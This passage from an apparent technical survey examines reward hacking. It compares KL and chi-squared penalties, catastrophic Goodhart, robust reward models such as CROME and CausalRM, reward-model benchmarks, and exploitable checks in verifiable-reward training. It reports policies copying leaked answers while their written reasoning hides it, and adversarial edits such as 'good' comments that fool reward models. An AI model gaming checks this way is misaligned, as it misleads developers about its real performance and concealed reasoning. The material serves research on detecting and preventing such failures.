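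These results show what the penalty can do at the right strength, which the experimenters found using the true reward. In traffic, setting the chi-squared penalty to a quarter of its best strength lowered the true reward from −1.15 thousand to −54 thousand. In the language-model test, chi-squared worked at more strengths than KL, beating the base policy at five of the nine tried, compared with two of nine for KL. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the chi-squared policies won 52% to 54% of comparisons with the base policy. The KL policies won 12% to 54%, a wider range because one of the five runs hacked the reward.

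### Errors with heavy tails

Chi-squared bounds depend on the variance of the reward model's error. How well a KL penalty works depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero.

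Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and a policy imitates the base policy except that it occasionally gives a hugely overrated answer. The table compares two such policies, each of which raises the average score by about 10. It also shows the KL divergence needed for the same increase when errors follow a standard normal distribution.

| How often it gives overrated answers | Their average error | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, normal errors |
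|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 30 million | 5 million |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the same gain with less KL divergence by favouring rarer, more extreme answers. With normal errors, favouring such answers takes more KL divergence, and a gain of 10 requires at least 50. Chi-squared divergence limits the gain in the heavy-tailed case too. The gain cannot exceed the error's standard deviation times √χ², so a gain of 10 needs a χ² of at least 133. This limit disappears if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite.

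If the true reward has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence is near zero cannot be much better than the base policy. The policy's score can therefore grow without limit while its true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. When the score has a heavy tail, the score minus β times the KL divergence has no maximum, so there is no exact optimum to find. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might still rise.

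The positive theorem concerns the exact optimum. If the score is the true reward plus an independent error, both with light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The theorem also requires an optimum to exist at every β, so the tails must fall faster than any exponential.

Independence is essential here, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. The invented reward model gives only three different scores, so its tail is extremely light, but a weak KL penalty still fails because the answer with the largest error is always wrong. The true reward in that example also has an upper limit.

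A similar pair of results holds for selection by a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. Suppose a system accepts only answers whose score exceeds t, and the error is independent of the true reward. As t rises, the average true reward of accepted answers returns to that of the base policy if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but can grow without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

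Developers can avoid the catastrophic case by capping each answer's score. Capping the policy's average score would not work, because a policy could get most of the capped reward from rare extreme answers and then lower its KL divergence by making them rarer still.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one built on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model were also close to normal, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

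Since samples of this size give little information about very rare answers, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts, and the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.02 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed pattern, in which large gains require almost no KL divergence.

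The theorems concern errors, but the measurements are of scores. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't show whether the error is independent of quality. Starling may therefore avoid the catastrophic case and still overrate long wrong answers.

### Training against the worst reward that fits

Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. This is a form of max–min optimisation in which the uncertainty set contains all rewards with that correlation.

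This time, split the true reward instead of the proxy: true reward = r × proxy + remainder. The remainder does not correlate with the proxy, so it can exploit only the part of the policy's change that does not already appear in the proxy gain. The exact worst case is

true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this gives 0.8 at χ² = 1, where Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.5, and −0.24 at χ² = 4, where theirs gives −0.25. In the example with long wrong answers, it raises the guarantee for the 88% policy from 76% to 88%.

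Both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the sharper bound does not certify any additional policies as improvements. The bounds guarantee different amounts of improvement, and so lead to different choices of policy.

As with the earlier bound, the formula applies to any policy that gives only answers the base policy could give. A separate theorem shows that the training algorithm approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve much, though it need not be the best policy. The theorem assumes that the base policy takes every relevant action with at least some minimum probability, and one of its error terms grows with the inverse square of that minimum. A long answer from a language model may have a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, which makes this error term too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

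The next table compares max–min training with ORPO, in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. The worst-case columns use the assumed r and leave out behaviour that the base policy never showed.

| Task | Assumed r | True gain, ORPO | True gain, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
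| Insulin | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max–min training improved both the worst case and the true reward in all five tasks. But every worst-case figure is negative, so the theorem did not guarantee any of these improvements. The base policy has a worst case of exactly 0, so it does better than the trained policies on the criterion that max–min training is meant to maximise. The exact optimum can't be worse than 0, so training did not reach it.

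The same gap appears when r is set too low. In theory, underestimating r is safe because the exact optimum still cannot do worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave more true reward than the base policy. At 0.1, the most cautious setting, the true reward was −1,428, compared with −1,004 for the base policy.

They chose the r with the best worst-case figure, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward. For insulin, this was 0.9, which gave a true reward of −48.2 thousand, although 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand. Assuming a higher r generally makes the worst case look better only because it excludes more of the possible rewards.

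### When the true reward is outside the set

Setting the assumed correlation r too high removes the guarantee even at the exact optimum. Suppose a policy has a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.5. If r is set to 0.8, the worst case is a true reward gain of 0.38. If the real correlation is 0.5, the policy could lose as much as 0.11 in true reward.

Liu and colleagues also try a smaller set of rewards, containing only weighted sums of known features. This excludes many implausible rewards and can yield a positive guarantee. In the traffic task, the policy trained this way had a worst case of +0.20 over weighted sums of speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. But the true reward depends on commute time, which is not among those features. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, the worst case fell to −0.12. In the pandemic task, where the proxy omits political cost, the worst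 case fell from +0.65 to −0.17.

The policies' true reward rose in both tasks, so leaving the set did not lead to reward hacking here, but it did void the guarantee that hacking was impossible. Proxies often leave out a feature, and a guarantee over known features does not protect against this.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A chi-squared penalty treats two equally rare answers alike, even if the reward model is much more likely to be wrong about one of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a penalty for best-of-n that varies with the answer. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. At selection time, each candidate's score becomes

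score − λ × (the small network's squared error on that candidate).

A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the typical answers, so its score is less trustworthy. The method changes which candidate the system selects and leaves the policy and reward model as they are.

The theorem concerns a much simpler setting. Each answer is a list of features drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum that depends only on a small subspace of those features. The learned reward is also a weighted sum. It agrees with the true reward on the subspace but may put any weights on the features outside it. Under further conditions on the two networks, the penalised choice beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(log n). As n grows, the gap between the penalised choice and the best candidate shrinks to zero as a fraction of the best candidate's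 reward.

Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 512 candidates then has an average true reward of 3.04, while the candidate that ordinary best-of-n picks averages 2.15. A penalty that removed the error completely would recover the difference.

However, the average true reward of ordinary best-of-n does not decline in this example. With normally distributed features and linear rewards, it either always rises with n, always falls or never changes, so it cannot rise and then fall as it does in experiments. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty can recover a missed improvement, but the pattern the method is meant to prevent cannot occur in the theorem's setting.

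The guarantee for large n may also require n to be very large. If the penalty measures distance from the subspace and there are ten independent features outside it, only about one answer in 15,000 has all ten within half a standard deviation of zero, so a set of 512 candidates would usually contain no such answer.

The assumption about the subspace can fail in two ways. First, the true reward may also depend on the unfamiliar features. If the reward model in the example were right about both parts, ordinary best-of-n would average 4.30, while a penalty that removed the second part would leave at most 3.04. Second, the reward model may be wrong about familiar features. If typical answers are often long and the reward model overrates length, the small network will reproduce the features of long answers well, so the penalty will not correct the bias.

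Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to n = 512 candidates per question. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
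|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The penalty therefore did more than correct uncertain scores. It also favoured answers that resembled ordinary GSM8K solutions, and on these tasks that resemblance predicted correctness better than the reward model did.

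Format explains at least some of this. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a concise correct answer in the requested format from 976th place among 1,000 candidates to first. A long wrong answer that ignored the format fell from first to 996th. Resemblance to typical answers also accompanies correctness without causing it, so a policy trained against this score could learn to imitate the format of a typical solution without getting the answer right.

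## What the theorems cover and what the benchmarks measure

CROME and CausalRM are methods for making reward models depend on causal features, and each has a theorem and a set of benchmark scores. The theorems describe idealised features and data, but the scores come from large neural networks trained on ordinary text, so high scores neither confirm the theorems nor are explained by them.

### CROME's theorem beside its experiment

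CROME trains a reward model on answers that a language model has rewritten one attribute at a time. The table compares CROME's theorem with the experiment that gave CROME its highest scores.

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned object | Weights of a quadratic reward | A 9-billion-parameter model that reads two answers and names the better one |
| Training data | Exact changes to one attribute, with known effects on the true reward | Original comparisons, rewrites by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ties |
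| Spurious features | Any number of yes-or-no attributes that no causal attribute affects | Whatever 23 kinds of edit change in the test texts |
| Conclusion | A limit on the error in the weights | The share of pairs ranked correctly |

The first row matters most because the theorem is about a reward function, but the best CROME model doesn't score single answers. This pairwise model takes a prompt with two answers and outputs the letter of the better one. To select from many answers, the system compares them one after another and keeps the winner each time. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the final choice depends on the order of the comparisons.

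*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also tests a Bradley–Terry version, which does give each answer a score. The next table covers both versions, built on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs containing answers to other questions. RewardBench is a widely used test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits the same items in ways that should not affect which answer is better.

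| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary training | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, CROME | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench is 5.3 percentage points in the pairwise version but only 2.0 in the Bradley–Terry version, which is closer to the theorem. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the Bradley–Terry version scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. Across the six combinations of base model and version, CROME beat RRM on these questions in three and lost in three. Safety and reasoning questions account for 92% of the pairwise version's lead.

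### What could explain CROME's gains

CROME does slightly worse than the other methods on data like its training set and better on the two outside benchmarks. A reward model could show this pattern because it relied less on spurious features, or because it had learned Gemini's judgement about safety and reasoning from 10 rewrites per original answer.

Changing the language model that writes the training data gives some evidence on this. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini, the pairwise version's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The paper takes the remaining lead as a sign that CROME's strength lies in its causal method. However, half or more of each lead disappeared, and a weaker model might supply less knowledge as well as make less precise rewrites. Training on the same number of Gemini-labelled pairs without single-attribute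 rewrites would help separate these explanations.

CROME's 8.0-point lead over RRM on reWordBench also partly reflects better accuracy before any edits. CROME already leads by roughly 5.3 points on RewardBench, though the two benchmarks weight their items differently. After the edits, accuracy falls by 15.1 points for CROME and 17.9 for RRM.

Ties also contribute to the result, although the theorem doesn't include them. The experimenters tried several kinds, such as paraphrases marked as equal to the original and pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question. Every version trained with ties did better than the one trained with rewrites alone.

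According to the paper, rare spurious features should matter more in best-of-n selection as n grows, because larger sets are more likely to contain them. GPT-4 preferred CROME's selected answer to RRM's in 28% of comparisons at n = 4 and 45% at n = 32. But ties also became less common. Excluding ties, CROME won 66% at n = 4 and 67% at n = 32, so its advantage hardly changed.

In a safety test, selecting from more answers made the outcome worse even with CROME. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.2% at n = 2 to 39.4% at n = 32, compared with a larger rise, from 32.8% to 42.1%, with an ordinary reward model.

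### CausalRM: what the theorem assumes and what the tests found

CausalRM has two lists of features and computes its score from the causal one. The recovery theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that the features in this list have the same distribution in every environment and contain everything needed to predict the reward. It doesn't prove that CausalRM's training produces such features. The theorem would apply equally to any other method whose features met those conditions.

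Yang and colleagues compare CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM learns features by contrasting good answers with bad ones, and InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. In each cell below, the first figure is for data like the training set and the second is for other datasets.

| Measure | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
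| Preference accuracy, maths | 67.9% / 83.0% | 68.3% / 82.2% | 66.1% / 82.5% | 70.1% / 85.6% |
| Preference accuracy, dialogue | 70.6% / 59.7% | 71.1% / 60.7% | 70.8% / 59.8% | 72.3% / 62.3% |
| Policy's correct maths answers after reinforcement learning | 67.8% / 83.1% | 72.5% / 88.5% | 48.0% / 49.9% | 74.0% / 89.6% |
| Preference accuracy, dialogue with a planted phrase | 59.2% / 53.9% | 62.2% / 56.9% | 66.8% / 57.3% | 70.6% / 61.2% |

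CausalRM has the best average in every row, although the ordinary reward model was more accurate on three datasets, MATH, ASDiv and SHP. In dialogue, a policy trained with CausalRM won 55% of comparisons with one trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 12%, with the language model Qwen3-Max as the judge. Two other judges gave nearly the same win rate, but one gave a loss rate of 24%.

When Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred maths answers by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for a reward model trained with the MMD penalty on length. This test measures the association between length and score, not the effect of changing length alone.

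Another of their tests does change one feature at a time, replacing the final answer in a correct maths solution with a wrong one and leaving the working unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model and 29% for InfoRM. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds to the final answer, which is a causal feature, but the test does not address spurious features. It is also weaker evidence that CausalRM can check the mathematics, because the new answer contradicts the working above it.

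Two components of CausalRM that the theorem doesn't cover contribute to its accuracy on familiar dialogue with the planted phrase. Removing the adversarial head, which is meant to enforce invariance, lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 67.3%. Removing only the two KL terms, which limit the information in each list, lowered it from 70.6% to 46.0%.

### What a good test score leaves open

CROME's theorem allows for any number of spurious attributes if they fit its assumptions. The experiments test particular ones, such as length, a stock phrase or a set of edits. A reward model can pass all these tests and still reward a confident tone, for instance. A failed test does not refute the theorem, because real text violates its assumptions.

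Benchmark averages can also hide severe failures. Yang and colleagues added their phrase to 30% of the test answers. If they did so independently for each answer, only the worse answer has the phrase in 21% of pairs, and only the better one has it in another 21%. Suppose a reward model always prefers the answer with the phrase when just one has it, and is otherwise right 70.6% of the time, like the ordinary model on unaltered pairs. Its overall accuracy would be 62%, even though it would be wrong on every pair in which only the worse answer had the phrase. The ordinary model did no better, scoring 59.2%, which was a drop of only 11 points from its accuracy on unaltered pairs.

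CausalRM's 1.7-point drop is also compatible with a larger failure. Its accuracy could have fallen by 18 points when only the worse answer contained the phrase and risen by 10 points when only the better answer did.

Averages also give little weight to the rare errors that optimisation finds. If 1% of answers are wrong but outscore all the others, accuracy on random pairs falls by at most about 2 percentage points. But picking the highest-scoring of 64 candidates selects one of these wrong answers 47% of the time, and picking from 512 does so 99% of the time.

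The test may also resemble the training data. Yang and colleagues tested with the same phrase they had planted in the training data. CROME learns from a language model's rewrites, and reWordBench includes a language model's paraphrases. A good result then shows that the method handles changes similar to those it was trained on, which is less than the theorem guarantees.

Finally, training the networks only approximates the objectives in the proofs. For example, CROME adjusts billions of parameters in one pass through the data, and nothing guarantees that the trained model has the small total weight that CROME's theorem relies on.

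### Edits that reverse a ranking

reWordBench is close to a direct test of the spurious-feature definition, under which a reward model is open to hacking if changing only spurious features can reverse a correct ranking. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench items. They tested ten leading reward models, from a field in which the best score 95% or more on RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, on the items that each edit applies to.

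| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% | 92% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters | 90% | 59% |
| Swapped formats for the final answers in maths | 95% | 73% |
| The comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "Bad" on every line of the right program, "good" on the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
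| The wrong program pasted below the right one, and vice versa | 93% | 15% |

The pasted code doesn't change what each program does, because it comes after a return statement and never runs. With the misleading comments, eight of the ten models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the lowest fell from 96% to 10%.

These two code edits are adversarial because applying them requires knowing which program is right. An ordinary answer would rarely contain such comments, but a policy trained against the reward model could learn to write "good" beside its own code. The paraphrases better reflect everyday errors, although a few may change the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

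In RewardBench's maths items, every preferred answer puts its result in a box and every rejected one puts it under a heading. A reward model that always chose the boxed answer would therefore get all these items right, so the benchmark credits the kind of reliance on format that developers are trying to remove. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, some models' accuracy fell by about 20 points, while one model's did not fall at all.

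The edits also change which reward model looks best. Among the seven models that score each answer, the one most accurate on unedited items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty, the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of it. The edits then reduced accuracy on hard chat questions by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the unedited questions but rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the edited ones. Surprisingly, the penalty hardly changed the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing these questions, which went from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Nearly all the benefit was on edits absent from training, so resemblance to the training data does not explain the improvement in this case.

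CROME's reWordBench scores are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. The original data were unavailable, so on the advice of the benchmark's creators, CROME's developers rebuilt it from its description. The developers used different language models for several edits and reported results for 23 kinds of edit.

### A benchmark that predicts selection better than training

Even a sound ranking test helps a developer only if it predicts how a reward model performs in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most sections, the reward model must pick the one right answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

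They used 113 reward models to select from 16 answers per question on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87. The models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the figure is less useful for choosing among the best few. Best-of-16 is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 from the base policy. Stronger optimisation can reach errors that rarely appear in 16 samples.

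The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

Another reason some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly is that they and the policy came from different starting models. This mismatch sharply lowered the policy's results, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Training the two on different prompts had a similar effect. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of using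 the finished model.

One section of the benchmark tests the differences between scores as well as their order. Each of its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. A reward model gets full marks only if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers.

The invented score that adds 0.2 points per hundred words would fail this test with answers of 100 and 400 words, although it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A short right answer scores 0.4 points more than a long wrong one, but a long right answer scores 0.6 points more than a short right one. A policy trained on this score would therefore gain more by lengthening a short right answer than by replacing a long wrong answer with a short right one.

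### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can have nearly equal accuracy and still train policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. (RRM-32B is unrelated to the RRM method that CROME was compared with.) Their accuracies differed by less than 1 point on each of three benchmarks. For example, they scored 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated with RRM-32B.

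Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models' written reasons. They had another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. In one example, someone's presentation had gone badly, and the reward model rightly preferred a sympathetic reply, but only because the reply used bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that failed the check, as did 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

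Across the reward models, ordinary accuracy had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with the average results of the policies trained with them. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reasons also pass, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96.

These correlations are based on seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. Without it, the results printed in the paper give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score is still the better predictor, but by a much smaller margin.

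A training experiment more strongly supports the idea that a judge's reasons matter. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with faulty reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both verdict and reasons were right cut that share to 29.2%. Across eight tasks, policies started at an average of 53.9 and reached 59.4 when trained with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 when trained with the judge also rewarded for its reasons.

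The check does not show which features the verdict depends on. A reward model could write a sound explanation and still have chosen the longer answer because of its length. Only editing the length would reveal this. The stricter score also measures agreement with Gemini-3-Pro, which both wrote the references and judged the matches. The second judge may have done better partly because it learned from those explanations.

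### Why ranking accuracy does not settle the outcome

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025), which Malik and colleagues cite, found that training is also affected by the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers.

The mathematics is simple for a policy that has one adjustable weight θ(y) for each answer y and gives answers probabilities proportional to e^θ(y). The slope of the average score with respect to θ(y) is

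π(y) × (score of y − average score),

where π(y) is the answer's probability. The squares of these slopes add up to at most the variance of the scores under the policy. If the policy's answers all score nearly the same, every slope is small and training is slow, even if the ranking is perfect.

Suppose one reward model scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect accuracy. For a policy that starts out right half the time, training with the second model is 50 times slower. With a KL penalty, the two models also have different best policies. At β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main experiments, the best policy is almost always right under the first model but right only 60% of the time under the second.

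Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but it would not help if the reward model separated answers clearly on some prompts and barely at all on others. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. This could partly explain the poor results with mismatched starting models, although Malik and colleagues did not test that possibility.

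Some ranking errors do no harm. If a reward model ranks two bad answers in the wrong order but scores a good one well above both, the optimal policy without a penalty is the same as under the true reward.

An error in the reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a middling one 0.8 and a bad one 0. The policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. Training on the true reward first moves almost all the probability to the middling answer. The best answer becomes rarer, and progress nearly stops because the policy's answers then have almost equal rewards. Training with a reward model that wrongly scores the middling answer 0 avoids this stage, and the probability of the best answer reaches 90% about 75 times sooner.

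The same error would be harmful if the policy could never produce the best answer, because training would then not favor the middling answer over the bad one. A benchmark counts the error the same way in both cases. To predict the error's effect, a developer needs to know which answers the policy gives and how much training will change the policy.

### Failures that no theorem models

Benchmarks can nevertheless reveal faults that no one thought to include in a theorem. CROME's theorem has no term for a comment that labels correct code "bad", and a coverage coefficient doesn't show that look-alike letters would confuse a reward model. Wu and colleagues found both problems by testing reward models on text edited in these ways. Their penalty on paraphrases had no proven guarantee, but answers selected with the resulting reward model beat those selected with an ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons.

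Training a policy can expose faults that a test of the reward model misses. InfoRM's preference accuracy on familiar maths problems was 1.8 points below that of the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with InfoRM answered 48.0% of those problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues traced the drop to formatting, as the policy often stopped early or left out the required box for the final answer. The answer-editing test gave a partial warning, because InfoRM's score usually did not fall when the boxed answer was changed to a wrong one, but the test never removed the box itself.

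## Reward hacking that the spurious-feature definition does not fit

Developers often train models for maths and programming without a learned reward model. Instead, a program compares the final answer with a stored solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because this reward is not learned from preference labels, misleading correlations in such labels cannot be the cause when a policy exploits the reward.

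### Three ways to pass without solving the task

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, list three kinds of loophole:

- The check may accept some wrong answers, for example because the tests miss certain inputs.
- The prompt or the surrounding files may give the answer away.
- The question may have so few possible answers that guesses often succeed.

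Guessing can account for many passes. If a model solves 30% of its five-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it passes 44% of the time, and about a third of those passes are lucky guesses. Training reinforces the faulty reasoning that led to each lucky guess.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studies leaked answers by putting the correct answer to each maths question in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in this setting. It passed 67.9% of test questions that came with the ID, but only 5.7% of its answers were still right when the ID was wrong. The same model trained without IDs was right 48.4% of the time. The written reasoning often looked sound and never mentioned the ID. Both papers call this implicit reward hacking.

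Exploitable checks are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks for agents that work in a terminal. Three language models told to look for shortcuts found them in 409 tasks, or 22%.

### Whether passing the check is a spurious feature

Any proxy that overrates an answer rewards some feature that adds no quality, even if that feature is only "passes the check without solving the task". Calling such a feature spurious only restates that the proxy is wrong.

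In another experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, the check accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Adding a minus sign to a wrong answer could therefore raise its reward from 0 to 1 without improving it. The spurious-feature definition uses this kind of edit. However, the experimenters wrote this rule by hand, so the minus sign did not need to correlate with correctness in any data.

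The definition also requires an edit that makes a worse answer score higher than a better one. If a check passes every right answer, a wrong answer can at most tie with a right one, so the definition, read strictly, never applies. The pair of rewards can still be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. A policy that solves half its problems and fails the check on the rest earns 0.5 under both rewards, while a policy whose answers are all wrong but pass the check 90% of the time earns 0.9 from the check and 0 in true reward.

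Counting ties would make the definition cover the minus sign, but not the leaked answer. With the leaked answer, the final number is correct, so accepting it is not an error in the check. The fault is in how the policy reached the number, so the experimenters test for it by changing the ID in the prompt and leaving the check unchanged. Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe this reward as underspecified because the true reward also depends on sound reasoning. Sound reasoning is a causal feature that the check leaves out.

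The leaked answer creates a misleading correlation in the policy's input. The ID always matches the answer in training, so the policy learns to copy it because that earns reward. The theorems about reward-model training apply to weights fitted to preference pairs. A fixed reward program has no such weights, so the theorems don't explain its faults or show how to remove them.

### How hacking grows under a fixed check

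*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed check that passes every right answer and some wrong ones. Right answers and the wrong answers that pass get the same reward, so the outcome depends on how training moves probability between them.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable weight per answer and one answer of each kind. Under exact gradient training, the logarithm of the ratio between the passing wrong answer's probability and the right answer's changes at the rate

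(1 − pass rate) × (probability of the passing wrong answer − probability of the right answer).

When a right answer and a wrong answer both pass, the more common one increases its lead over the other. Suppose the right answer starts at 10%, the passing wrong answer at 20%, and a failing answer at 70%.

| Pass rate | Right answer | Wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 75% | 17% | 58% |
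| 93% | 13% | 80% |
| 98% | 8% | 90% |

The right answer becomes more common at first and then almost disappears, even though the reward keeps rising. The best policy under a KL penalty would instead multiply the probabilities of both passing answers by the same factor, so the right answer would approach 33% as the penalty weakened. In this example, the right answer therefore almost disappears because of the path that training takes.

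Moya, Thornley and Lin produced a similar failure in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the check covered only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

Ordinary test suites can do much less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests passed many programs that failed the larger set, and nearly half of these had real bugs. After 400 steps, the two versions' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, and the model already wrote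 the same wrong programs before this training. Zhang does not extend the result to larger models or longer training.

### Detecting a shortcut that the reasoning hides

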